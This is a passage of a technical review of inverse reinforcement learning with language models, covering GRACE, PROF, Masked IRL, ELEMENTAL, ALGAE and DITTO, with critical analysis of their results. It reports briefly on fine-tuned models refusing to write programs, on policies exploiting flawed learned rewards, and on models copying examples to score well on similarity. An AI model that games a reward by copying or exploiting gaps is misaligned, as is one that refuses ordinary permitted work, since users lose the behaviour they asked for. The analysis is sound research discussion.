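On Hopper, Walker and Ant, GRACE's lead over GAIL with 200 demonstrations was no larger than the variation between seeds. GRACE clearly beat AIRL only on Ant. On Humanoid, GAIL and AIRL both beat GRACE and matched the results of training on the true reward. Humanoid has the longest list of numbers describing its state, and Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble reasoning about so many at once.

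Neither version of the paper gives the number of expert demonstrations that GRACE used here, even in the appendix, so readers cannot compare sample efficiency on these tasks. If GRACE had about ten, it beat GAIL on all four robots with the same amount of expert data, but if it had 200, it roughly tied GAIL on three and lost on the fourth.

The Hopper program in the paper is also very different from the maze programs, and it contains no concept of hopping. GRACE let the model write a function that compared each feature statistically between expert and negative states. The resulting reward is a weighted sum of numbered features, with weights that follow the differences between the two sets of states. A simple classifier would produce something similar, and pretraining on text about robots probably contributed little.

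The comments in this program are also wrong. They describe a bonus when either of the first two features is negative, because these features are usually negative in expert states. The code applies a penalty instead, since it multiplies a negative number by 2 and adds the result to the reward. A value of $-1$ in one of these features lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and a value of $+1$ lowers it by 2.

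Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still reached 95 to 97% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. The program gives its largest bonus to feature 5, which is forward speed in the standard version of Hopper, so that term may explain most of the agents' performance. A person can find the mistake by reading the code, but someone who relied on the comments would misunderstand the reward. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* criticises Eureka's rewards, which are also programs, as hard to interpret.

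### Setting a timer on a phone

The third test used recordings of people operating Android phones, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight each of pausing and running a stopwatch. The researchers used 80% of the demonstrations to write the rewards and kept the rest for testing. About 800 recordings from other apps served as negative examples.

The timer program works on a text description of the screen. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering correct digits, and 100 for the complete time. For a five-minute timer, the user types 5, 0 and 0. The reward is 0.43 after the first digit, 0.67 after the second and 100 after the third.

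If the instruction asks for 90 seconds, the program converts this to 1 minute 30 seconds and checks for the digits 1, 3 and 0. A keypad that shows 90 seconds would therefore earn only the 0.2 for the tab, even though the time is right. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that one broken assumption can make a program fail completely, whereas a neural network might degrade gradually.

Agents trained on GRACE's rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but neither group improved much, and the average success rate across the three tasks stayed between about 0.68 and 0.72. According to the first version of Sapora and colleagues' paper, the agent could already do the stopwatch tasks almost perfectly before training. If it always succeeded on those, its success rate on the timer task would have been at most 16%. The rewards seem to have done no harm, but the experiment is weak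 evidence that they can teach an agent a new phone task.

### Unequal inputs

The claim that eight demonstrations can outdo 2,000 rests on BabyAI, where GRACE had an advantage in its input. Its programs read a grid of exact codes for every object, colour and direction, and the language model that wrote them was also given a picture of the maze. GAIL's classifier, a small vision-language model with half a billion parameters, had to learn to identify the same things from pixels when the researchers fine-tuned it on images.

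In the first version of the paper, Sapora and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the state that completed the task in each demonstration. It was right 94% of the time with text and 49% of the time with images. GAIL faces a somewhat different problem, but the result suggests that the input format could matter there too. A GAIL classifier that read the grid instead of images might have needed far fewer than 2,000 demonstrations.

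GRACE's programs also receive the instruction. Sapora and colleagues say their method needs no description of the task, and they gave the language model no source code or explanation of the environment. However, one of the maze programs extracts its target from a phrase such as "the red ball", and the timer program reads the time from the user's request. An instruction to open the red door nearly defines the reward, once a program encodes how the grid represents "red" and "open".

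The experiments therefore lack an obvious baseline, in which the language model writes the program from the instruction and random trajectories alone. Accuracy improved as the number of demonstrations rose from one to eight, so the demonstrations helped, but without this baseline we can't tell how much of the final accuracy the model could have reached without them.

Sapora and colleagues report that GAIL almost never succeeded on most tasks with only eight demonstrations, and they left those results out of their table. With equal numbers of demonstrations, GRACE's lead would be even larger. But they also say they collected about 500 expert trajectories per task, so it is unclear how GAIL could train on 2,000.

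The agent's own experience didn't give GRACE an advantage over GAIL. GAIL collects new trajectories throughout training, while GRACE wrote its maze rewards from the initial recordings alone. In MuJoCo, GRACE did use the agent's trajectories, so both methods had new negative examples. Unlike GAIL, GRACE also needed language model calls. Rewriting 20 programs in each of 100 generations takes 2,000 calls, which matches the average the researchers report for each robot.

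GAIL and AIRL are no longer the strongest adversarial imitation methods. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) presents DAIL, which beats the best human-designed methods and trains more stably. Sapora and colleagues also didn't test GRACE against few-shot IRL methods, such as the one in *Generalize and Guide*, which breaks rewards into parts. GRACE's lead over GAIL therefore doesn't show that it would beat DAIL or few-shot IRL.

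### The same objective with a different search

An IRL method needs an objective, a set of possible rewards and a way to search that set. GRACE takes its objective from AIRL, but its rewards are Python programs instead of neural networks. Because code has no gradient, GRACE searches by having a language model rewrite the programs instead of using gradient descent. The BabyAI experiment therefore compares two kinds of IRL, and its result doesn't mean that prompting beats IRL.

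Both changes could reduce the number of demonstrations needed. A neural network with millions of weights can separate eight successes from eight failures in countless ways, most of which fail on new mazes. Fewer short programs can separate them, and the language model proposes only a small fraction of those. It is much more likely to write "the agent faces the target" than "the agent stands in the fourth column", even if both fit the recordings. This is like starting the earlier Bayesian example with eight candidates instead of 1,024.

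Sapora and colleagues credit both the simplicity of code and the language model's priors, but their experiments don't separate the two effects, and either could be the main cause. A search that edited the same kind of program at random would show how much the language model adds, and a neural network trained on the exact grid would show how much the programs add.

The prior may become less useful with more demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues think deep IRL could find patterns in millions of demonstrations that would be hard to express in a program, and they doubt that GRACE could make good use of so many. GRACE is also weak on rewards that depend on appearance, because it is hard to write code that recognises a cat from pixels. They suggest letting the programs call pretrained image classifiers, or combining code with a small neural network.

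### One demonstration as an examiner

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) separates the prior from the demonstration more clearly. A language model writes reward programs from a description of the task and its states and actions, with no demonstration in the prompt. The method then ranks the programs using a single expert trajectory and a large set of existing recordings of unknown quality. The ranking requires neither a true reward nor any environment steps.

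It relies on two assumptions. A good reward should give the expert a higher return than the other recordings, and a higher return than copies of the expert's trajectory with random noise in the states and actions. The score of a program is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[R(\tau_i^u) \leq \lambda\right] + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left[R(\tau_h^n) < \lambda\right]\right),$$

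where $R$ is the return under the program, the $\tau_i^u$ are the $N$ other recordings and the $\tau_h^n$ are the $H$ noisy copies. The threshold $\lambda$ is the expert's return plus a small tolerance, so that a few equally good recordings don't count against the program. If 90% of the recordings and 70% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold, the program scores 0.8. The language model then compares the best program with the worst and uses the differences to write better ones.

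On D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot behaviour, this method matched or beat recent alternatives on many datasets. Sun and colleagues also report that agents sometimes did better when trained on its rewards than on the true ones.

The score alone couldn't have found these rewards, because some useless programs pass it. A program that gives 1 at every step, for example, gets a perfect score. If the expert's trajectory has 1,000 steps and the tolerance is 5%, the threshold is 1,050, while every noisy copy and every recording of the same length has a return of 1,000. A reward of zero everywhere, the old problem with Ng and Russell's method, scores only 0.5 because the noisy copies tie with the expert. A language model that has just read a description of a walking robot is unlikely to propose a reward of 1 at every step, which is why one demonstration can be enough to choose among the programs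 it proposes.

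## Language models that tell inverse reinforcement learning which features matter

In GRACE and PROF, a language model writes the whole reward program. Other researchers use the model only to pick out the aspects of a scene that matter, and use IRL to work out from demonstrations how much each one counts. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut the number of demonstrations a robot arm needed by a factor of up to 4.7. The baseline was also an IRL method and received the same instructions, so the comparison isolates the language model's contribution better than GRACE's comparison with GAIL does. The main risk is that the model leaves out something the person cares about.

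### Coincidences in a few demonstrations

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that is unrelated to what the expert wanted. Suppose an expert guides a robot arm around a laptop five times, and the cup in its gripper happens to tilt left each time. A reward network can fit the recordings by rewarding distance from the laptop, a left tilt or both. If it rewards only the tilt, the robot may later carry a tilted cup straight over the laptop.

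Such coincidences are likely when the state has many components. In Hwang and colleagues' task, 13 of the 19 numbers that describe the state are irrelevant to avoiding the laptop. Suppose each irrelevant number is equally likely to be above or below its usual value in any demonstration, independently of the others. The chance that a particular one falls on the same side in all five demonstrations is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the 13 does so is $1 - (15/16)^{13}$, about 57%. With ten demonstrations, that chance falls to 2.5%.

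Early IRL methods limited this problem because people chose a few features by hand. A network that takes the raw state as input removes the need for hand-chosen features, but it can fit any coincidental pattern in that state.

More data doesn't always help. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of trajectories. On three simulated tasks, the networks predicted at least 92.8% of new comparisons correctly. But policies trained on these rewards succeeded in only 10%, 60% and 1% of episodes, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true rewards.

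On one task, reaching for a target, removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy. On another, feeding a person with a spoon, the policy failed because nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction without limit. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. A list of relevant features wouldn't have prevented this, since the spoon's position is a relevant feature.

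### A penalty for using irrelevant inputs

Masked IRL trains one reward network for many instructions. The 19 numbers it reads are the position and orientation of the gripper (12 numbers), the positions of a person and a laptop (three each), and the height of the table. For each demonstration, GPT-4o reads the accompanying instruction and a description of these numbers, then marks each one as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This list of marks is the mask, $m$. Training minimises

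$$J(\theta) = L_{\text{IRL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_{j=1}^{19} (1 - m_j)\left| r_\theta(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r_\theta(s \mid \ell) \right|\right].$$

The first term is the usual maximum-entropy loss. In the second, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component $j$. The second term penalizes the network if adding this number changes the reward even though GPT-4o marked the component as irrelevant. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 10 in simulation and 1 on a real robot.

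If the reward were a weighted sum of the components, the average penalty for component $j$ at each step would be half the size of its weight. The method therefore works like the regularisation that kept the walker's grass penalty finite, except that it applies only to inputs the language model labels as irrelevant.

Setting the inputs marked irrelevant to zero is simpler, but one wrong mark then removes information permanently. To see the difference, suppose the walker takes route A on nine trips out of ten, each step has a penalty of 1, and the language model wrongly marks the grass as irrelevant. Suppose also that training subtracts a multiple of the grass penalty $c$ from the average log-likelihood of a trip.

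| Treatment of the grass | Estimated $c$ | Predicted trips across the grass | Route a machine would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked as relevant | 4.2 | 10% | A |
| Wrongly marked, charge of 0.1 | 3.4 | 20% | A |
| Wrongly marked, charge of 0.5 | 1.6 | 60% | B |
| Wrongly marked and deleted | 0 | 88% | B |

The demonstrations can override a wrong mark only if the soft penalty is weak enough. The machine still avoids the grass when the penalty is small, but above 0.4 it cuts across the grass, as it does when the feature is deleted.

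### Handing over a coffee mug

Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that hands over a mug. The five features that could matter were the mug's angle and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. For each feature, a simulated user wanted more of it, wanted less of it or didn't care. This gives $3^5 = 243$ possible users, or 242 without the user who didn't care about any of the features.

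The researchers trained the network on 40 of these preferences and fine-tuned it on 30 others, with ten demonstrations of each. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the learned reward ranked a pair of new trajectories in the same order as the true reward. The main baseline, LC-RL, used the same network and instructions without masks. Another baseline deleted the masked inputs. The researchers tested both masking methods with GPT-4o's masks and with perfect masks derived from the true preference.

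Masked IRL matched or beat LC-RL throughout, by up to 15%. Deletion also beat LC-RL when the masks were perfect, but it did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Masked IRL stayed ahead of LC-RL even with GPT-4o's masks.

Hwang and colleagues report that Masked IRL generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference, and that LC-RL needed 4.7 times as many to perform comparably. That would be about 24 demonstrations if the ratio holds at that point, but the text gives no count for LC-RL and describes 4.7 as a maximum in one place and an average in another. Deletion needed at most 33% more demonstrations than the penalty, which suggests that most of the saving came from having masks at all.

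The network trains on five demonstrations for each of 40 preferences, or 200 in total. A new user benefits from what the network learned from earlier users, as in meta-IRL.

For the test on a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. (MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* mentions 50 demonstrations, but that is the number of preferences.) The researchers then used each learned reward to pick the best of a set of test trajectories for a new preference. They measured regret, which is how far the chosen trajectory fell short of the best available one under the true reward. Compared with LC-RL, Masked IRL had 59.4% less regret with perfect masks and 44.8% less with GPT-4o's masks, so GPT-4o's mistakes removed about a quarter of the improvement that perfect masks gave. The researchers did not train an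 agent on these rewards by trial and error, which would have been a harder test.

### "Stay away" from what?

People often give vague instructions. If someone says only "Stay away" while guiding the robot arm around a laptop, neither the words nor the path identifies the laptop as the thing to avoid. Masked IRL gives GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and prompts it for a fuller instruction that would explain why the two paths differ. The distances below are invented for illustration.

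| Path | Closest distance to the laptop | Closest distance to the person | Height above the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 5 cm | 60 cm | 20 cm |
| Demonstration | 30 cm | 55 cm | 20 cm |

Compared with the shortest path, the arm moved away only from the laptop, which suggests that "Stay away" refers to the laptop, even though the person is further from the arm. The arm also came 5 cm closer to the person, which a robot might take as a wish for it to be near them, but the instruction "Stay away" makes that less likely.

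People also had to supply knowledge about this particular scene. The prompt instructs the model to judge distance from the laptop horizontally and distance from the table vertically, and a similar prompt for the masks specifies which axis of the gripper points up.

In tests with six simple preferences, GPT-5's suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows how the clearer instructions changed the masks' precision and recall in picking out relevant components.

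| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Clarifying the instructions removed many irrelevant components and a few relevant ones, but the reward still improved overall. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL with vague ones. This result slightly overstates the method's performance, because the researchers ran GPT-5 five times and trained on the most accurate set of clarifications, which a real user couldn't identify.

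Hwang and colleagues think deletion failed because it removed relevant inputs, but GPT-4o kept all of them in this test, where the instructions were clear. It may have wrongly dropped inputs when instructions involved several features at once, which the test did not include.

A person can also say directly why they prefer one trajectory to another. In Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues' *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), each choice comes with a short explanation. If the training examples always pair a large red box with a small blue one, the choices alone don't show whether size or colour matters, but an explanation such as "because it picks up the large box" does. The method splits its numerical representation of a trajectory into a part aligned with the stated reason and a remainder, then trains the first part to account for the choice. In tests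 that included swapped colours, its rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines'.

### Features from a model, weights from demonstrations

Masked IRL selects from a fixed list of numbers. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) describes an earlier method in which a vision-language model writes the features itself. GPT-4o receives the simulator's code for the state, a description of the task and pictures from a demonstration, then writes a Python function that computes features such as forward speed or the distance from a gripper to a handle.

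IRL sets the feature weights by comparing the expert's total for each feature with that of a policy in training. GPT-4o then uses both sets of totals to revise the features. In Eureka, by contrast, a language model writes the whole reward function from text.

The researchers used nine simulated robot tasks, with five demonstrations of each from policies trained by RL. The table gives the best score from three seeds for six of the tasks. Higher scores are better.

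| Task | IRL without GPT-4o | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 7.00 |
| Humanoid | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 5.07 |
| Open a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| AllegroHand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 23.70 |
| ShadowHand | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.15 |
| Quadcopter | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.27 |

IRL without GPT-4o's features learned little on most tasks. ELEMENTAL beat Eureka on every task except Quadcopter. Its average gain over all nine tasks was 42.3%, and its median gain was about 24%. The average counts ShadowHand as a 100% gain because Eureka never produced a program that ran for that task.

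Features seem easier for GPT-4o to write than complete rewards. About 80% of its first feature functions ran without errors, compared with fewer than half of Eureka's first reward programs. However, ELEMENTAL took an average of 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for Eureka, mainly because IRL repeatedly runs the policy to compare feature totals.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o had memorised the public rewards for these tasks. When they reversed the order of the numbers that describe the Ant robot's state, Eureka's score fell from 6.88 to 5.96, while ELEMENTAL's hardly changed, from 8.49 to 8.47. ELEMENTAL also beat Eureka under weaker gravity and when the robot had to run backwards. Its reported average lead of 41.3% includes the original task; on the three altered versions alone, the lead was 47%.

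It is less clear what GPT-4o learned from the pictures. On ShadowHand, removing the expert pictures cut the score from 2.71 to 0.03, but replacing them with pictures of random behaviour cut it only to 2.33. GPT-4o may have needed to see the robot hand more than the expert's movements. On the cabinet task, only expert pictures led to any success. IRL used the expert demonstrations in every case.

### How well the division of labour works

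*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, the best test of the two roles. GPT-4o compares a demonstration with the best trajectory under the current reward, names one missing feature and writes code for it. IRL then refits the weights, and the cycle repeats until the reward explains the demonstration.

The next table averages results over four tasks in which an arm carries a cup. In these tests, the relevant object had moved since the demonstrations. A score of 1 means the learned reward led to the best possible trajectory, and 0 means it led to the worst.

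| Source of the features | Source of the weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (random trajectory) | – | 0.37 |
| Raw state | IRL | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, all at once from text | IRL | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, all at once from text | GPT-4o | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, one at a time from comparisons | IRL | 0.70 |

IRL on the raw state did no better than chance. When IRL used GPT-4o's full list of features, many of them irrelevant, the weights it learned were no better than GPT-4o's own guesses. Fitting the weights to demonstrations seems to help only after something has shortened the list. ALGAE did have an advantage because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it started with all but one or two of the true features.

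A learner that doesn't know which of 19 components matter has to choose among $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possible subsets. If each demonstration favors the right subset over any other by a factor of four, as in the earlier Bayesian example, the learner needs 12 demonstrations to be 95% sure of the right one, whereas a correct mask identifies it without any.

Demonstrations are more useful for quantities that people rarely put into words. In one of ALGAE's tests on a real robot, with three demonstrations per task, the person preferred to hold a watering can at a certain height above a plant pot. A demonstration shows that height, which the phrase "water the plant" leaves out.

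Masked IRL's simulated test leaves much less for IRL to infer. Every feature that mattered had a weight of 1 or −1, so an instruction to stay close to the table and away from the laptop nearly determines the reward. A useful baseline would have been a reward that a language model wrote from the instruction alone. ELEMENTAL does include such a baseline, Eureka, but both methods used GPT-4o, and the models of late 2026 may choose weights much better.

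### When the model leaves something out

Leaving out a feature has the same effect as a prior that excludes the truth. Suppose the language model omits the grass, so that IRL can explain the walker's trips only by the cost of a step, $d$. The walker still takes the longer route nine times out of ten, which requires $-2d = \ln 9$, or a step cost of about −1.1. This negative cost implies that the walker enjoys walking. The resulting reward predicts the recorded trips perfectly, but a machine trained on it would take detours wherever possible.

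If the designer had fixed the step cost at 1, the mistake would be visible, because the model would predict route A on only 12% of trips. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this kind of mismatch to infer when the list of rewards a robot can represent is incomplete. The robot estimates how closely a person's behaviour follows each reward on the list. If a person keeps pushing a cup towards the table and none of the rewards involves distance from the table, the behaviour looks nearly random under all of them.

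They warn that this works less well when the robot can represent more rewards, because a wrong reward may then fit the behaviour, as it did for the walker who enjoys walking. A language model that supplies many features could therefore make a missing feature harder to notice.

ELEMENTAL's revision step has a similar limitation, since it compares totals only for the features already in the program. A policy could match every total and still spill the coffee if no feature measures the cup's tilt. ALGAE shows the language model complete trajectories, which could reveal the tilt. But its stopping rule used the true features, which a user's robot wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues also say ALGAE works only where the language model's prior agrees with the desired behaviour.

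In Masked IRL, the person can cause the omission by not stating a preference. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" may also want the cup upright and keep it upright in every demonstration. If the mask marks the cup's orientation as irrelevant, the penalty makes the network less likely to learn this preference. The clarification step is unlikely to add it, because the prompt requires GPT-5 to keep the original wording and only fill in what is missing.

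A robot can instead ask about possible gaps. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from the idea that people keep a feature fairly constant across demonstrations when they are paying attention to it. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, either the person doesn't care about it or they were concentrating on something else. In their model,

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\tau)\right),$$

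where $\phi_i$ is a feature, $\theta_i$ is how much it matters to the person, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully they demonstrated it. Demonstrations reveal only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$, so carelessness and indifference look the same. The robot therefore says which feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations that take it into account.

In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, naming the neglected feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average, a small gain. New demonstrations without an explanation lowered it by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first lowered it by 0.016. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested whether the explanation helped, not whether the robot could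 identify the neglected feature.

Merker and colleagues also use a language model, GPT-5.2, to decide in advance which features are relevant to the task. If the model wrongly rules out a feature, the robot will never ask about it.

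## Demonstrations of text: prompting compared with training on a learned reward

Most of the demonstrations discussed so far were movements, but people can also demonstrate by writing. Someone who wants a language model to write emails in their style could put a few old emails in its prompt, or train a model on a reward inferred from the same emails. In a 2024 user study comparing the two, people preferred the emails from the trained model, although it was much weaker than the prompted model before training. Later studies of rewards learned from text used hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and other language models wrote most of them.

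### Writing as a sequence of actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In RL terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a finished answer is a trajectory. The transitions are trivial because each action just adds a token to the text. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out that this environment is simpler than the ones researchers usually use to study imitation. The learner knows its dynamics exactly, and trying out a policy uses only computing time.

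The usual way to train on written demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each expert token given the text before it. This is behavioural cloning, and its weakness is that the model only trains on continuing the expert's text but has to continue its own text when it writes.

IRL adds a comparison with the model's own text. It looks for a reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and assumes that the expert's answers come from the policy

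$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(r(x,y)/\alpha\right)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model (often the SFT model), $\alpha$ sets how strongly the policy stays close to it, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum-entropy model, except that answers with equal rewards now have the same relative probabilities as under the reference model. The gradient is again a term for the expert's answers minus one for the policy's.

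Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) turn this gradient into a training method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards: Alignment Without Explicit Human Preferences* (a different paper from Gumbsch and colleagues' robotics paper, which has the same main title). They pair each expert answer with the policy's answer to the same prompt and train a reward model to score the expert's higher. Then they train the policy on that reward and repeat the process with new answers.

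On a summarisation task with 10,000 demonstrations, the method raised a small model's win rate against the demonstrator from 24% after SFT to 33%. The demonstrator was a larger model already trained on human preferences, so the method benefited indirectly from preference labels even though it used none.

They also trained a reward model on recorded dialogues and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Its average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as guessing. This is probably because the only negative examples were the model's own answers to ordinary chat prompts, so training would seldom have contrasted a harmful answer with a safe one.

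### Ranking a person's texts above the model's drafts

DITTO, the method in Shaikh, Lam and colleagues' *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), needs fewer than ten demonstrations from one person. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the person's texts.
2. Have the model write several drafts for each prompt that the person answered.
3. Rank the person's texts above all the drafts, and drafts from later rounds above earlier ones.
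4. Train the model to favour the higher-ranked text in each pair, then return to step 2.

In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare the person's text with a current draft, 20% compare it with an older draft, and 10% compare drafts from different rounds. With ten drafts for each of seven texts, a single round gives 70 pairs of the first kind, and nobody has to label them. The extra pairs show the training algorithm how the model's writing differs from the person's, but they contain no new information about the person's taste.

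The ranking assumes that the person's text is better than any draft and that the drafts improve from round to round. Nothing guarantees the second assumption, though Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually held.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The reward is still there implicitly, and rearranging the policy formula gives it:

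$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha \log Z(x).$$

An answer has a high reward if training made it much more likely than it was under the reference model. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt.

For example, suppose training has made a person's email $e^{20}$ times as likely as before and one of the model's drafts $e^{10}$ times less likely. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the email's reward exceeds the draft's by $0.1 \times (20 + 10) = 3$. Under the preference model that DPO assumes, the probability that the person prefers the email is then $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95%.

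### Prompting and training on the same texts

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors. Half had written emails and blog posts, and the other half had written news articles. They used seven texts by each author to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, and put the same seven texts in the prompts of Mistral 7B and GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the results by comparing two generated texts with another text by the author and picking the more similar one. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others. SPIN is an earlier method that also trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own text.

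| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4, seven examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B, seven examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| Mistral 7B with SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Mistral 7B with SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B with DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that examples in the prompt improved results by an average of about 21 percentage points for Mistral and 23 for GPT-4, although the GPT-4 scores in their table differ by 33. Changing the number of examples in the prompt brought no further improvement. DITTO improved with more texts, but three gave most of the benefit of seven.

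Training had the clearest advantage over prompting when both methods used Mistral. On the emails and blogs, prompting the stronger GPT-4 worked better than fine-tuning Mistral, and DITTO's lead over prompted GPT-4 wasn't statistically significant.

In the user study, 16 people each wrote four emails, two for each of two tasks they had chosen. They could start from a GPT-4 draft and often changed nearly half of it. They then compared emails that the different methods had produced for two other tasks, without knowing which method had produced each one.

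| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with DITTO | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B with SFT | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with neither | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant. Many of the participants were PhD students with prompting experience, yet their own instructions worked slightly worse than their four emails.

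One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of model answers to compare labels with demonstrations. Training on all 500 pairs worked less well than DITTO with four demonstrations. The demonstrations took much less human effort, but this comparison involved only one person.

DITTO also has drawbacks that prompting avoids. Training on seven texts took 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for SFT, and each person needs a separate set of trained weights. The trained models also lost some general abilities and often refused to write programs. Switching off the added weights for such requests fixed this.

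These experiments compare ways of writing text. They don't show whether a prompted model could use the same emails to judge which drafts their author would like, as in-context reward specification requires. The GPT-4 judge did something similar when it compared new texts with one real example. Its ranking of the trained and prompted methods broadly agreed with the participants', but Shaikh and colleagues didn't use its judgments as a reward for training.

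### Imitating a style in 2025 and 2026

Later studies suggest that prompting still doesn't reproduce personal style well. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on 400 ordinary authors, giving them five texts by each author and a summary of what to write. They checked the results with classifiers trained to recognise each author. The models did fairly well on news and emails but poorly on blogs and forum posts, and adding more examples helped only a little.

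Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026, including Claude Opus, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They picked 100 product reviewers with especially consistent styles for the models to imitate. They counted an imitation as successful if its measured distance from the author's style was below the cut-off that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

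Most of the models struggled. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the examples far more than human authors repeat themselves. An RL agent rewarded for similarity to the demonstrations could likewise score well easily by copying them.

The two studies support the finding that examples in a prompt capture style only partly. But neither included DITTO or any other trained model, so they can't show whether DITTO's advantage over prompting would hold if both used a stronger model.

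### Turning a prompt into a reward

A demonstration in a prompt can also define a reward for each token, without any request for a verdict. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses the change in log-probability that the demonstration causes. If $c$ is the demonstration, the reward for token $a$ after text $s$ is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s, c) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Suppose the model ends 2% of its emails with "Cheers", but 30% when its prompt includes one of the person's emails. The reward for "Cheers" is then $\ln 15$, about 2.7. If the same email lowers the probability of "Regards" from 40% to 10%, the reward for "Regards" is about $-1.4$. Training on these rewards teaches the model to write as if the demonstration were in its prompt, even when it isn't.

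The paper derives this as a form of IRL in which the prompted model stands in for the expert's policy, so the reward is limited by how well the model learns in context. If the model doesn't pick up some aspect of a person's style from the emails in its prompt, the reward won't include it.

### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

SFT seems to learn only a policy, but Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is equivalent to a special case of an IRL method called inverse soft-Q learning. The proof treats tokens as actions, without discounting or any extra limit on the reward. If $V(s)$ is the value of the text so far, the log-probability of a token under the fine-tuned model is

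$$\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The two value terms act as reward shaping, as in AIRL. When summed over a complete answer, they cancel except for the value of the prompt, so the answer's log-probability equals its total reward minus that value, which is constant for a given prompt.

Using log-probabilities directly as a reward works badly, because they are never positive and every extra token can only lower the total. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token answer scores $-6.9$ and a 100-token answer $-69$. Li and colleagues' method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, therefore subtracts the log-probability under a version of the model saved halfway through SFT:

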